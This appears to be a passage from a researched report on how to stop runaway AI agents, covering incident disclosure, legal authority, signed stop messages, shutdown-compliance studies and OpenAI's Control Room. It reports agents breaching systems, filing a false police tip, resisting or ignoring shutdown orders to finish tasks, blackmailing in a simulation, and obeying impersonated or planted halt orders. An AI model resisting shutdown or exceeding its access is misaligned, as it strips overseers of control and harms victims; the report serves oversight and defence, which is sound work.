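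OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a reasonable example of what the victim should get back. It described how the agent got in, which program files and settings it read, and the small test file it created. It also listed what OpenAI had found no evidence of, including access to patient records and continuing access to the server. OpenAI offered a briefing with supporting evidence as well. Services Australia sensibly checked its own logs to confirm that the agent had done no more than the email described.

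The recipient of a report also has to guard against impersonation. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. People can fall for the same trick. An operator can often reasonably pause an agent on an unverified report, but it should call back on an independently published number before it hands over logs or access.

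### Delays in telling those affected

Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, unlike Hugging Face, had to rely on the developer to tell them, and each waited more than eleven weeks. Google notified the three companies that Gemini had entered, but the date is not public.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer knew | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
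| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Three companies (Google) | May | End of July | No published date |

The Medicare delay was 83 days by Australian dates. TechRadar gives 84 days, probably because it counted from the US date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, which it found in a review of past activity begun after the Hugging Face incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that this review covered 50 petabytes of data. The remaining 29 days or more are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already documented the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but also said that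 the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Under a 90-day retention policy, the records from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, and Services Australia was still checking its logs the next day.

In Philadelphia, most of the delay was in detection. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police waited 81 days in all, nearly as long as Services Australia did.

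In the Gemini case, by contrast, the four months often quoted run from the breaches in May to Google's public confirmation in September, so they don't show how long the three companies waited to be told. Google says it made sure they knew, and a spokesperson told The Business Times that it had also notified the authorities (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). It saw no need to announce the breaches publicly because the model had done no damage and, by Google's account, had stopped in all three cases.

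That may have been enough for the three companies, but others could have learned from an earlier announcement. Irregular's tests had also led to breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the firm says all the breaches were part of the same issue. It told the four developers in late July. They disclosed the breaches separately, Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Until Google's disclosure, outsiders could easily have mistaken a single fault for several unrelated ones.

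OpenAI has given two accounts of when it will notify people. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nine days later its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company contacts an affected organisation once it is confident that it has identified something, but he gave no deadline. Singapore has asked the companies to share details immediately, but Lehane says some governments would rather have a thorough analysis first.

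A company could satisfy both kinds of government with two messages. The first, sent on suspicion, need only tell the victim which system and dates to check and ask it to keep its logs. The second can provide the analysis. Some first messages will be false alarms, but keeping logs for a few extra weeks takes little effort.

### What each party may do

Finding the operator doesn't settle who may stop the agent. Each party generally has authority only over the systems it controls, though the details depend on the country and the contracts.

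| Party | What it can usually do by itself | What it can't do without permission or a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Halt its agent, cancel its own keys, shut down its own machines | Enter a victim's system to undo what the agent did |
| Host | Suspend a customer's machine under its terms of service | Give the customer's data to the victim |
| Model provider | Refuse inference to an account under its terms | Enter the customer's systems to shut down the harness |
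| Victim | Block accounts, cancel access it granted, take its own service offline | Log in to the machine the agent runs on, or disable it |
| State | Use existing powers, such as warrants, court orders and export controls | Order a halt where no law gives it the power |

If a victim hospital finds, in the agent's traffic, a password for the server where the agent is running, it may record the password and report it to the host. Logging in and killing the process might take a minute and would probably work, but it would be unauthorised access to somebody else's computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes that a crime, with no exception for victims of an intrusion. Logging in could also do harm, because the server may belong to another victim, perhaps another hospital, and the first hospital can't see what else is running on it.

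Using an agent to do the same thing would be no safer legally. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. A victim that used its own agent against the intruder could fit that description.

Some defensive measures are less clear-cut. The hospital can slow down the intruder's connection or leave decoy files for it to find, since both happen on its own systems. A decoy that runs code on whatever machine opens it is much riskier, because its effects reach a computer the hospital has no right to touch. The hospital should get legal advice on such measures before it needs them.

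The operator faces a similar limit. OpenAI's agent left a test file on the Medicare server, but OpenAI couldn't lawfully have gone back in to delete it without permission from Services Australia.

Hosts often have the power to act but little reason to do so on a stranger's word. If they suspend the wrong customer, they may lose that customer and face a claim for damages. The Centre for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has proposed making cloud providers liable for AI systems that have escaped human control and are running on their hardware, according to a House of Lords Library briefing of January 2026. Liability would give hosts a reason to look for such systems and develop ways of shutting them down, though they might also cut off innocent customers to protect themselves. The UK had no AI-specific legislation when the Library published the briefing.

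### Who decides inside an organisation

Authority can be unclear within a single company as well. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology gets to stop an agent that is part of business software. An opinion article in Gulf News notes that technical staff may know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk staff know what an interruption would affect. It recommends agreeing in advance who may stop an agent and who may approve a restart.

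A company can avoid a long search for someone with authority by making stopping the default. The article describes a rule at OpenAI that responders to its most severe monitoring alerts should pause the activity unless they can show, within 30 minutes of receiving the alert, that it is false. Only someone who wants the agent to continue has to produce evidence. The clerk at the manufacturer, who lost 20 minutes looking for someone who could approve a stop, might have saved the day's payments under a similar rule. But 30 minutes is a long time for an agent that can place an order every few seconds, so a company may want to pause payments automatically while responders check the alert.

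### Four parts of a working stop

Perez argues that people who talk of a "kill switch" treat stopping as an engineering problem, when it is also a matter of legal and institutional design. He divides it into four parts:

- **Technical affordances** are what can be interrupted, at which point, by whom, how quickly and at what risk of collateral harm.
- **Interruption authority** determines who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection.
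- **Epistemic triggers** are the evidence or signals that are enough to justify stopping.
- **Epistemic standing** determines whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

All four are simple for an escalator. The button is visible, anyone may press it, and recognising the danger takes no expertise. People may still not act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Wrongful use is also a risk, since a sudden stop can injure riders.

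Perez contrasts the escalator with three harder cases. Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff have to follow a sequence. Halting one train affects others on the network, so railways coordinate their stops. An AI agent's activity is spread across models, tools, cloud services and users that different parties control, and the agent may also resist being stopped, so a law that requires a stop button addresses only part of the problem.

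### Three legal approaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must build this capability, and the organisation using the system must arrange the oversight. Users must also suspend a system when they have reason to think it presents certain risks. Perez finds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. The duties cover only uses that the law classes as high-risk, and paying supplier invoices is probably not one of them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

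Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to IT Brew, the bill would require companies that develop the most powerful systems to keep a working technical means of halting them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Congress had not enacted any federal scheme for stopping AI systems by early October, when Perez published his study.

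California is at an even earlier stage. In a 2026 executive order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to develop recommendations, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. Companies don't have to build anything until the recommendations become binding rules. The checks are still a useful addition, because a developer can have a shutoff for years without learning whether it works.

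All three approaches focus on whether an agent can technically be stopped. They would not help the hospital much, because it has no way to stop a stranger's agent itself and needs to know whom it can ask to do so.

### The law and the record of incidents

Perez finds the same gap in a survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Korea's provision for an "emergency shutdown", for example, applies only when an agency requests it. Perez also finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a company may have such a procedure for its own agents outside its published framework, but outsiders cannot enforce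 it.

Perez studied how often people stop harmful AI systems, using about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different developers independently coded each incident, following a protocol he had fixed beforehand. He kept 1,213 incidents for the analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical capacity to stop the system was usually missing. If that is right, giving regulators the authority to halt agents will achieve little until operators and hosts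 can reliably halt them.

More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped. Perez reads this as an early sign of the problem agents pose. The pattern may also arise because people quickly notice a crashed vehicle or a deleted database, while a biased score can go unnoticed for years.

The database contains incidents that someone reported, usually because harm had occurred, so the 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop an agent fail. If an operator halts an agent before it does any damage, the incident may never be recorded, which makes stops look rarer than they are. Many of the incidents also involve a deepfake or a fraudulent message, where there may be nothing ongoing to stop.

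The coding also has limits, so the broad pattern is more credible than the exact percentages. Fixing the protocol in advance and using models from rival developers reduces the risk that the researcher or a single model shaped the result. But two language models can make the same mistake, especially when a news report omits a stop that took place. The models also had to judge whether a stop that never happened would have been possible, and an incident report may contain very little information about that.

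Perez proposes emergency powers over infrastructure, enforceable access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators, backup measures for stops that fail, and a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where it can be halted. Access to evidence would most help someone in the hospital's position, who can't see the operator's records and has no right to demand them.

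### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already stopped AI models without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those filters. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

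Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the safeguards.

The government had cited that bypass as its reason but disclosed no specific national security finding. It never published the order, a form of export control, or stated its legal basis. The executive order on AI signed a week earlier did not provide one, and expressly stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models before release. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. It objected, but agreed to the delay under voluntary agreements.

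Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Outsiders can't judge the first of these objections while the government's evidence stays secret, which supports Anthropic's case for a transparent process. The point about other models is weaker, because it could equally be a reason to restrict those models. The absence of harm is also a weak objection, since an emergency stop is meant to happen before harm occurs.

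The order was about foreign nationals, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic could only withdraw the models from everyone at once. Any agent that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its inference mid-task, whether or not anyone had a complaint about that agent. A provider that can suspend particular accounts or uses can comply with a narrower order, if the issuing authority knows enough to write one.

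Legislators could let the government order a short emergency stop before a full hearing, then require it to give reasons within days and let a court review them. If a full hearing had to come first, the stop would be useless against an agent that does its damage in an afternoon. Aviation regulators can already act first. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration used an emergency order to ground two models of the Boeing 737.

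## Sending a stop signal to the agent

Once someone with authority has decided to stop the invoice agent, they can send it a message telling it to stop. This takes seconds, and it lets the agent finish the record it is updating, note where it stopped and list the sub-agents it has started. If the agent instead loses power halfway through updating 300 supplier records, one record may end up with a new account number and an old bank name.

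If the agent acknowledges the message but keeps ordering payments, the responder knows that requests aren't working and can stop relying on them.

A stop signal works only if the agent receives it, recognizes it as an order and complies, so it can't be the only measure. The signal could also warn an uncooperative agent that someone is about to cut off its access. Responders therefore need to have an enforced stop ready before they send the signal.

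### How aircraft signal to each other

When a fighter intercepts an airliner, the two crews may have no common language and no working radio contact. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has a small set of signals for this situation. According to ICAO's *Manual concerning Interception of Civil Aircraft* (1990), the fighter flies slightly above and ahead of the airliner, usually on its left, where the captain can see it. It rocks its wings and flashes its navigation lights, which means the airliner must follow. The airliner replies with the same signal, then follows as the fighter turns slowly onto a new heading.

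The other signals are just as simple. A fighter pilot who lowers the landing gear and flies over a runway is ordering the airliner to land there. If the fighter breaks away in an abrupt climbing turn, the airliner may go. The airliner's crew can switch all its lights on and off at regular intervals to signal that they can't comply, or at irregular intervals to signal distress. The FAA's *Summary of Interception Procedures* lists the main signals and replies in two short tables.

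The crews also try the radio, starting with the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. If they share no language, the fighter pilot uses five set phrases, such as FOLLOW and YOU LAND. The airliner's crew has nine, including WILCO (understood, will comply), CAN NOT and REPEAT. They say each phrase twice.

Like the signals used to intercept aircraft, a stop signal for agents needs a small, fixed vocabulary, which leaves less room for misreading. The vocabulary should include a reply for an agent that has understood but can't stop safely yet. The sender needs an acknowledgement, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls "indispensable" in an interception, and a second channel in case the first fails. The sender should also decide beforehand what to do if no reply comes. For aircraft, ICAO's rule is to keep watching until the aircraft lands or leaves the restricted airspace, then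 report it to the authorities.

### Helios Airways Flight 522

ICAO warns that a silent crew isn't necessarily hostile. The crew may be dealing with a malfunction or a hijacker, may have misunderstood the signals or, in rare cases, may be suffering from a lack of oxygen.

Fifteen years after that edition of the manual, two Greek fighter pilots encountered such a case. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 flying from Cyprus to Athens with 121 people on board failed to pressurise as it climbed. Its pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew the programmed route and then circled near Athens. Nobody on board answered the radio. The fighter pilots flew alongside and saw an empty captain's seat, a first officer slumped over the controls and motionless passengers in oxygen masks.

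A flight attendant later reached the cockpit. He eventually noticed one of the fighters and gestured to its pilot, but didn't follow it. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

From a distance, the airliner had seemed under control because it was flying a steady, sensible course. An agent can likewise keep working through its task list when nobody is directing it. The attendant's gesture also shows why a responder should record acknowledgement and compliance separately, because someone may receive a signal but be unable to act on it.

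### Deciding in advance what happens when contact is lost

The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft controls it from the ground over a radio link and cannot send it commands if the link fails. Operators therefore program the aircraft's response before take-off. It may circle for a set time while it tries to reconnect, then fly a planned route and land at a chosen place. In the United States, it can also transmit code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. Controllers who know the plan can keep other aircraft out of the way.

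Sahoo proposes a similar rule for military agents. Each agent would report its state to the operator at scheduled times. If it missed a report, or the operator didn't confirm one, it could take only reversible actions until contact resumed.

The manufacturer could apply such a rule to its invoice agent by making the harness require a signed renewal of the agent's permission every ten minutes. If a renewal didn't arrive, the agent could still read invoices and draft payments but couldn't send them. After half an hour without a renewal, the harness would save the agent's notes and end the run. The timer has to be in the harness because the model could ignore a timer it was only asked to respect, just as it could ignore a stop signal.

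### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A stop message is much easier to fake than a fighter outside the cockpit window, because anyone can type one. An airliner has one crew, but an agent may have sub-agents on several services, and a message to one may not reach the others. ICAO notes that a crew may need several minutes to notice an interceptor, and in that time the invoice agent could order dozens of payments. An airliner also has to land eventually, but an agent can run for as long as someone pays for its machines, so a responder who followed ICAO's rule of watching and waiting could wait indefinitely.

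A second channel is also harder to provide for an agent. A crew that misses a radio call may still see the fighter, but two messages to an agent both reach the same model as text, so a model that disregards one may well disregard the other. An independent channel has to go to the harness, which can act whether or not the model complies.

The lost-link rule is harder to apply to agents than to drones. A drone can detect that its radio link has failed, but an agent may normally work for hours without hearing from anyone, so it can't treat silence as a warning unless the operator has arranged to send regular messages. Anyone who can block those messages can then stop the agent. A drone can also end almost any flight safely by landing, whereas the safe way for an agent to stop depends on its task. The invoice agent can stop between two payments without harm, but an agent that stops halfway through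 changing a hospital's network settings may leave the wards without access to patient records. The operator therefore has to define a safe state for each kind of task before the agent starts.

### A stop message, field by field

The manufacturer's message to its invoice agent might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking | The manufacturer's duty security officer, with a phone number |
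| Proof of authority | A digital signature that the harness can check |
| Scope | Invoice run 4471 and every sub-agent it started, but not the payroll agent |
| Required action | Order no more payments, start nothing new, finish the record now open and stop |
| Acknowledgement | The message number, the last completed action, anything unfinished and all sub-agents and queued payments |
| Deadline | Reply within 20 seconds |
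| Consequence of silence | The duty officer will end the agent's access |

A signature proves authority better than a password, because anyone who reads a password in one message can reuse it in another. The operator signs the stop request with a private key kept away from the agent, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key, which it received before the task began. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to shutdown requests, signs the whole request together with the task's identifier and the time. An attacker then can't change the wording or use the request against a different task, and the harness can reject an old copy. The check runs outside the agent's tools, so the agent can't alter the result.

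The stop signal's scope must name the sub-agents as well as the main agent. The signal must also state the required action precisely, because an agent can interpret "leave your work in order" as permission to finish the task. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) provides a message format with a sensible rule for this. An agent that receives a halt may complete only the smallest step needed to leave its work in a safe state, and an unfinished task is never a reason to continue.

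The message should say explicitly that the deadline is for the reply. One of the requests that Biyani and colleagues tested told the agent that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop. A model called Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The right length for the deadline depends on the task. Two minutes would be far too long for an agent that makes payments, because an agent that can place an order every five seconds could place 24 in that time.

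The acknowledgement shows that the agent received the message, but the responder should treat its contents as leads to check. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for withdrawing an agent's permissions across several services. In this design, a reply to a cancellation request doesn't count as proof that anything has stopped, and the shutdown stays marked as "draining" until each registered service has supplied its own evidence.

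Responders should decide in detail beforehand what they will do if the agent doesn't reply, but the message needs to state only that silence will have a consequence. Listing which keys the officer would cancel, and in what order, would help an uncooperative agent prepare. A dramatic threat may also be unwise. Perez recounts an experiment in which Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company and threatened them with decommissioning. The models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario was contrived and didn't test the wording of stop messages, but responders lose nothing by leaving the threat out.

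### Strangers, rescuers and forged orders

Suppose the hospital leaves a message in its records system telling the intruding agent to stop. The hospital is entitled to do this, but the agent can't tell that the message is genuine. Developers train agents to distrust instructions found in web pages, files and emails, as a defence against prompt injection. An agent that obeyed the hospital's message would probably obey a fraudster's as well. A well-trained agent may therefore ignore a genuine stop message, and this would be reasonable given the information it has.

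Biyani and colleagues measured both sides of this conflict on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They first sent genuine stop orders as plain text, with nothing to show who had sent them. In the main experiment, the agents could ask for a signature check. The researchers also planted a false emergency halt, which the agents should not have obeyed, 32 times for each model in files and query results that the agents read.

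| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine order, no signature | Failed to stop for a genuine order, signature available | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
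| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed the most genuine stop orders also tended to obey the most planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the planted orders, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of them but also ignored almost half of the genuine ones. The best evidence for signatures comes from Fable 5, which ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders when it couldn't check them and none when it could.

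The signature may not account for all of the improvement, because the models in the runs where it was available also had clear instructions on how to register a decision to stop. The runs with planted orders had no signature system, so the results don't show how many forgeries one would catch.

Signatures help the operator, but the hospital has no key that the agent recognises, so its best option is to contact the operator, who has one. Governments could make it easier to stop the agent by requiring every harness to accept an emergency key held by a public authority. A victim could then get help at any hour without first finding the operator. But anyone who stole the key could halt every agent that accepted it, including agents doing urgent work.

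The hospital does have authority over its own systems, which it can use without a key. It could post a notice on its login screen instructing automated visitors to leave. An agent can reasonably obey this notice without verifying it, because if the notice is false, the agent loses access to only one system. The agent shouldn't obey the notice if it also includes instructions to abandon other work, delete files or hand over permissions. The hospital should put the notice where only its administrators can write, because anyone who can edit a patient's file could plant a false notice in it.

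Munirathinam tested notices of this kind in June 2026. Agents connecting to a server to check its free disk space received a "deny" notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three runs and continued in all three. Without the notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice caused the withdrawals.

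None of the agents withdrew in the 176 runs in which a milder notice asked them only to slow down or take care, so they weren't leaving just because a notice looked official. In an earlier, smaller test, GPT-4o ignored the deny notice in four of five runs when its instructions stated that the server's owner had authorised the work. Ignoring the notice is arguably correct if the owner did authorise the work, but the operator of a stray agent may have given it the same assurance about the hospital.

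For a broader order from an unknown sender, an agent could pause briefly and ask its operator. Under a similar ICAO rule, a crew that receives instructions conflicting with those of an intercepting fighter asks for clarification but follows the fighter in the meantime. The operator would have to limit how often strangers can trigger a pause, or an attacker could stop the agent by sending a false order every minute.

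### Early shutdown tests

In May 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models would comply with a shutdown. It gave them a series of easy maths problems, warned them that the machine might shut down before they finished and told them to allow it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. The models from Google, Anthropic and xAI complied every time.

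Palisade's researchers later expanded the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Perez reports that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this gives a misleading picture of models in general, because most of the interference comes from one model, Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

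The models' reasons for resisting shutdown are also disputed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setting and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance disappeared once the prompt gave priority to complying with shutdown. That is good evidence of confusion in one model, but clearer instructions don't work on every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that a prompt urging compliance cut interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Perez also notes that most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than in the user's message.

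Whether an agent is confused about its task or trying to survive, the responder still has to stop it.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent may be harder to turn away once it has begun a task than when it first arrives. Munirathinam asked agents to check a server's health, which took about four harmless commands, and sent a "halt" message after the first or second. The message appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as an ordinary message in the conversation in another 20. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none stopped in any of the 40 runs. They issued an average of about two and a half more commands after the message.

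The agents never mentioned the halt when it appeared in the command output. That may be the right response, because an order there looks like a planted instruction. But when the halt came in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs and still finished the job. They typically completed the check and wrote their summary before mentioning that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. An agent's drive to finish a task can evidently override a request that it has noticed and understood.

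This doesn't hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the halt in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini in none. In a separate simulated task, six models were asked to stop and did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. When the harness ended the run after detecting the halt, all 120 runs stopped. The design guaranteed this result, which mainly shows that the mechanism worked with six different models.

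The study had a single author, used small samples and tested mostly older models. An agent with only two or three commands left might also have been finishing its task rather than defying the order. The results are evidence that compliance varies greatly between models, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents in use today would comply.

Biyani and colleagues' October 2026 experiment is much larger and uses newer models. They took records of agents at work, inserted a stop order at different points and asked seven models to continue from there. In all, they ran 63,000 tests using six wordings of the order, and a signature check was available throughout. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

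Those rates are low, but if an operator told 1,000 agents to stop and 3.6% carried on, 36 would still be running. The researchers also tested only the model's answers. They didn't carry out its commands or end a live process, so an answer agreeing to stop counted as success.

In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the order's signature and received confirmation that the order was genuine. Some of those agents put finishing or submitting their work first. The failure count may be slightly harsh, because in about 18% of the failures in these sessions the agent accepted the order but chose the option to defer. If a stop message offers "cannot stop safely yet" as a reply, the agent should therefore have to give a specific reason, the reason should go to a person, and the reply shouldn't extend the deadline.

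Responders also can't rely on an agent to announce that it is refusing. On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop issued their next command without registering a refusal or asking for more time.

### Testing the signal with control probes

Sahoo's control probes let an operator check during normal work whether its own agent will stop, which it can't learn from published averages. The probes are small corrections that the agent can't distinguish from routine commands. For example, the manufacturer might send a signed order to skip address checks for ten suppliers. If the log shows that the agent skipped the checks for nine, the correction had 90% of its intended effect. Before an agent enters service, Sahoo would require at least 90% for large corrections and 60% for moderate ones. Nobody has yet tested these proposed thresholds against real incidents.

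An agent that obeys 100 probes out of 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 probes without a failure. Both figures hold only if the agent would respond to a stop signal in an emergency as it does to a probe.

Biyani and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 6.1% of tests overall but in 18.2% when the order was a plain request to stop now. Kimi K3 failed in 1.8% overall but in 7.4% when the stated reason was an emergency elsewhere in the company. An operator that always used the same wording for its probes could miss such differences, so it should vary the wording, the stated reason and the point in the task at which it sends them.

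The operator should also be careful about using the probes as training material. Perez cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that an AI system trained with rewards can learn to avoid interruptions, or even seek them out, if it is interrupted repeatedly. If the developer trains the agent's next version on logs full of probes, that version may learn to recognise them, and its record of obeying them will be much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a real order.

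## Cutting off what the agent needs to keep acting

If the invoice agent ignores a stop signal, the manufacturer can still stop it, because the model can only request payments. Conventional software carries out those requests, as Perez points out, so the manufacturer can block them by cancelling a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

Even a developer who managed to build an obedient agent would need such measures. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that an agent scoring every outcome on an ordinary numerical scale can't represent the rule that disobeying a shutdown order is never permissible. If disobedience carries a penalty of 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 justifies it, and any other finite penalty has the same flaw. The designer can instead rank the stop order above every other objective, but this works only if the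 surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

### Seven points of intervention

Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. In a note, he adds the channel agents use to communicate with each other, which came to light in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The list is not exhaustive, and its order does not indicate which to shut off first.

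Responders need a slightly different breakdown, based on who controls each resource. Stopping the model or its servers cuts off the agent's inference, and the same company usually controls both. Access to tools depends on keys, the tools themselves and network connections, which may each belong to a different party. The times in the table start when an authorized person or program gives the order.

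| Point | Who usually controls it | How fast it acts | What can keep running | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Model provider | Within a minute, if a mechanism is ready | The harness and any program the agent has started | Requests the harness has already carried out |
| Harness process | Operator or host | Seconds | Sub-agents elsewhere and scheduled jobs | Orders that other systems have accepted |
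| Credentials | Whoever issued them | At once, or when a token expires | The agent, with any other keys it holds | Copies of data it read with the key |
| Tools | Operator or the tool's supplier | From the next request | The agent, using other tools | Changes the tool has completed |
| Network | Operator or host; a victim, on its own network | Seconds to minutes | The agent, on machines it can still reach | Data that has already left |
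| Channel between agents | Owner of the shared service | From the next message | Each agent separately | Messages that other agents have read |
| Machine, chips and power | Host, data centre or electricity supplier | Seconds to minutes for one machine | Sub-agents and copies on other machines | Effects on other systems; it may also destroy logs |

Every row has an entry in the last column. Stopping the invoice agent at all seven points would still leave Friday's payment in the bank's queue. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot of stop": messages sent, orders placed and records changed, including records in the operator's own systems. He also cites a survey by Hang Su and colleagues that found many deployed agents lack the rollback functions that would help contain such failures.

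### OpenAI's Control Room

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused inference from its frontier models in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. That stopped harmless runs along with dangerous ones. On 9 November 2026 the company announced a more selective mechanism. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to all of its research inference, that can pause or stop a single job. It works as follows, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026):

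1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier and links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with the identifier to an inference engine, which runs the model on its chips.
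4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces the output only if the answer is yes.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

The block doesn't depend on the job's own code, which can keep running and sending requests but gets no output. It also covers every model the job uses, because they all check the same identifier.

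OpenAI put the stop function in the inference layer rather than in the code of each job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it did so because research jobs are decentralised and their code changes often, whereas the inference layer has fewer and more uniform paths to protect. This is a sound choice for agents too, because an agent that can run commands may be able to reach the code of its own job but ordinarily has no reason to have access to the inference engine.

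The block can take up to 35 seconds to work because the engines cache Control Room's answers. Research jobs send so many requests that the engines don't check each one with Control Room, but reuse a recent answer for a short time. If an engine received approval for a job just before the stop order, it can keep serving that job until the approval expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. The engines would then presumably have to check every request against the current record, which would greatly increase traffic and leave no margin for a brief interruption of the service.

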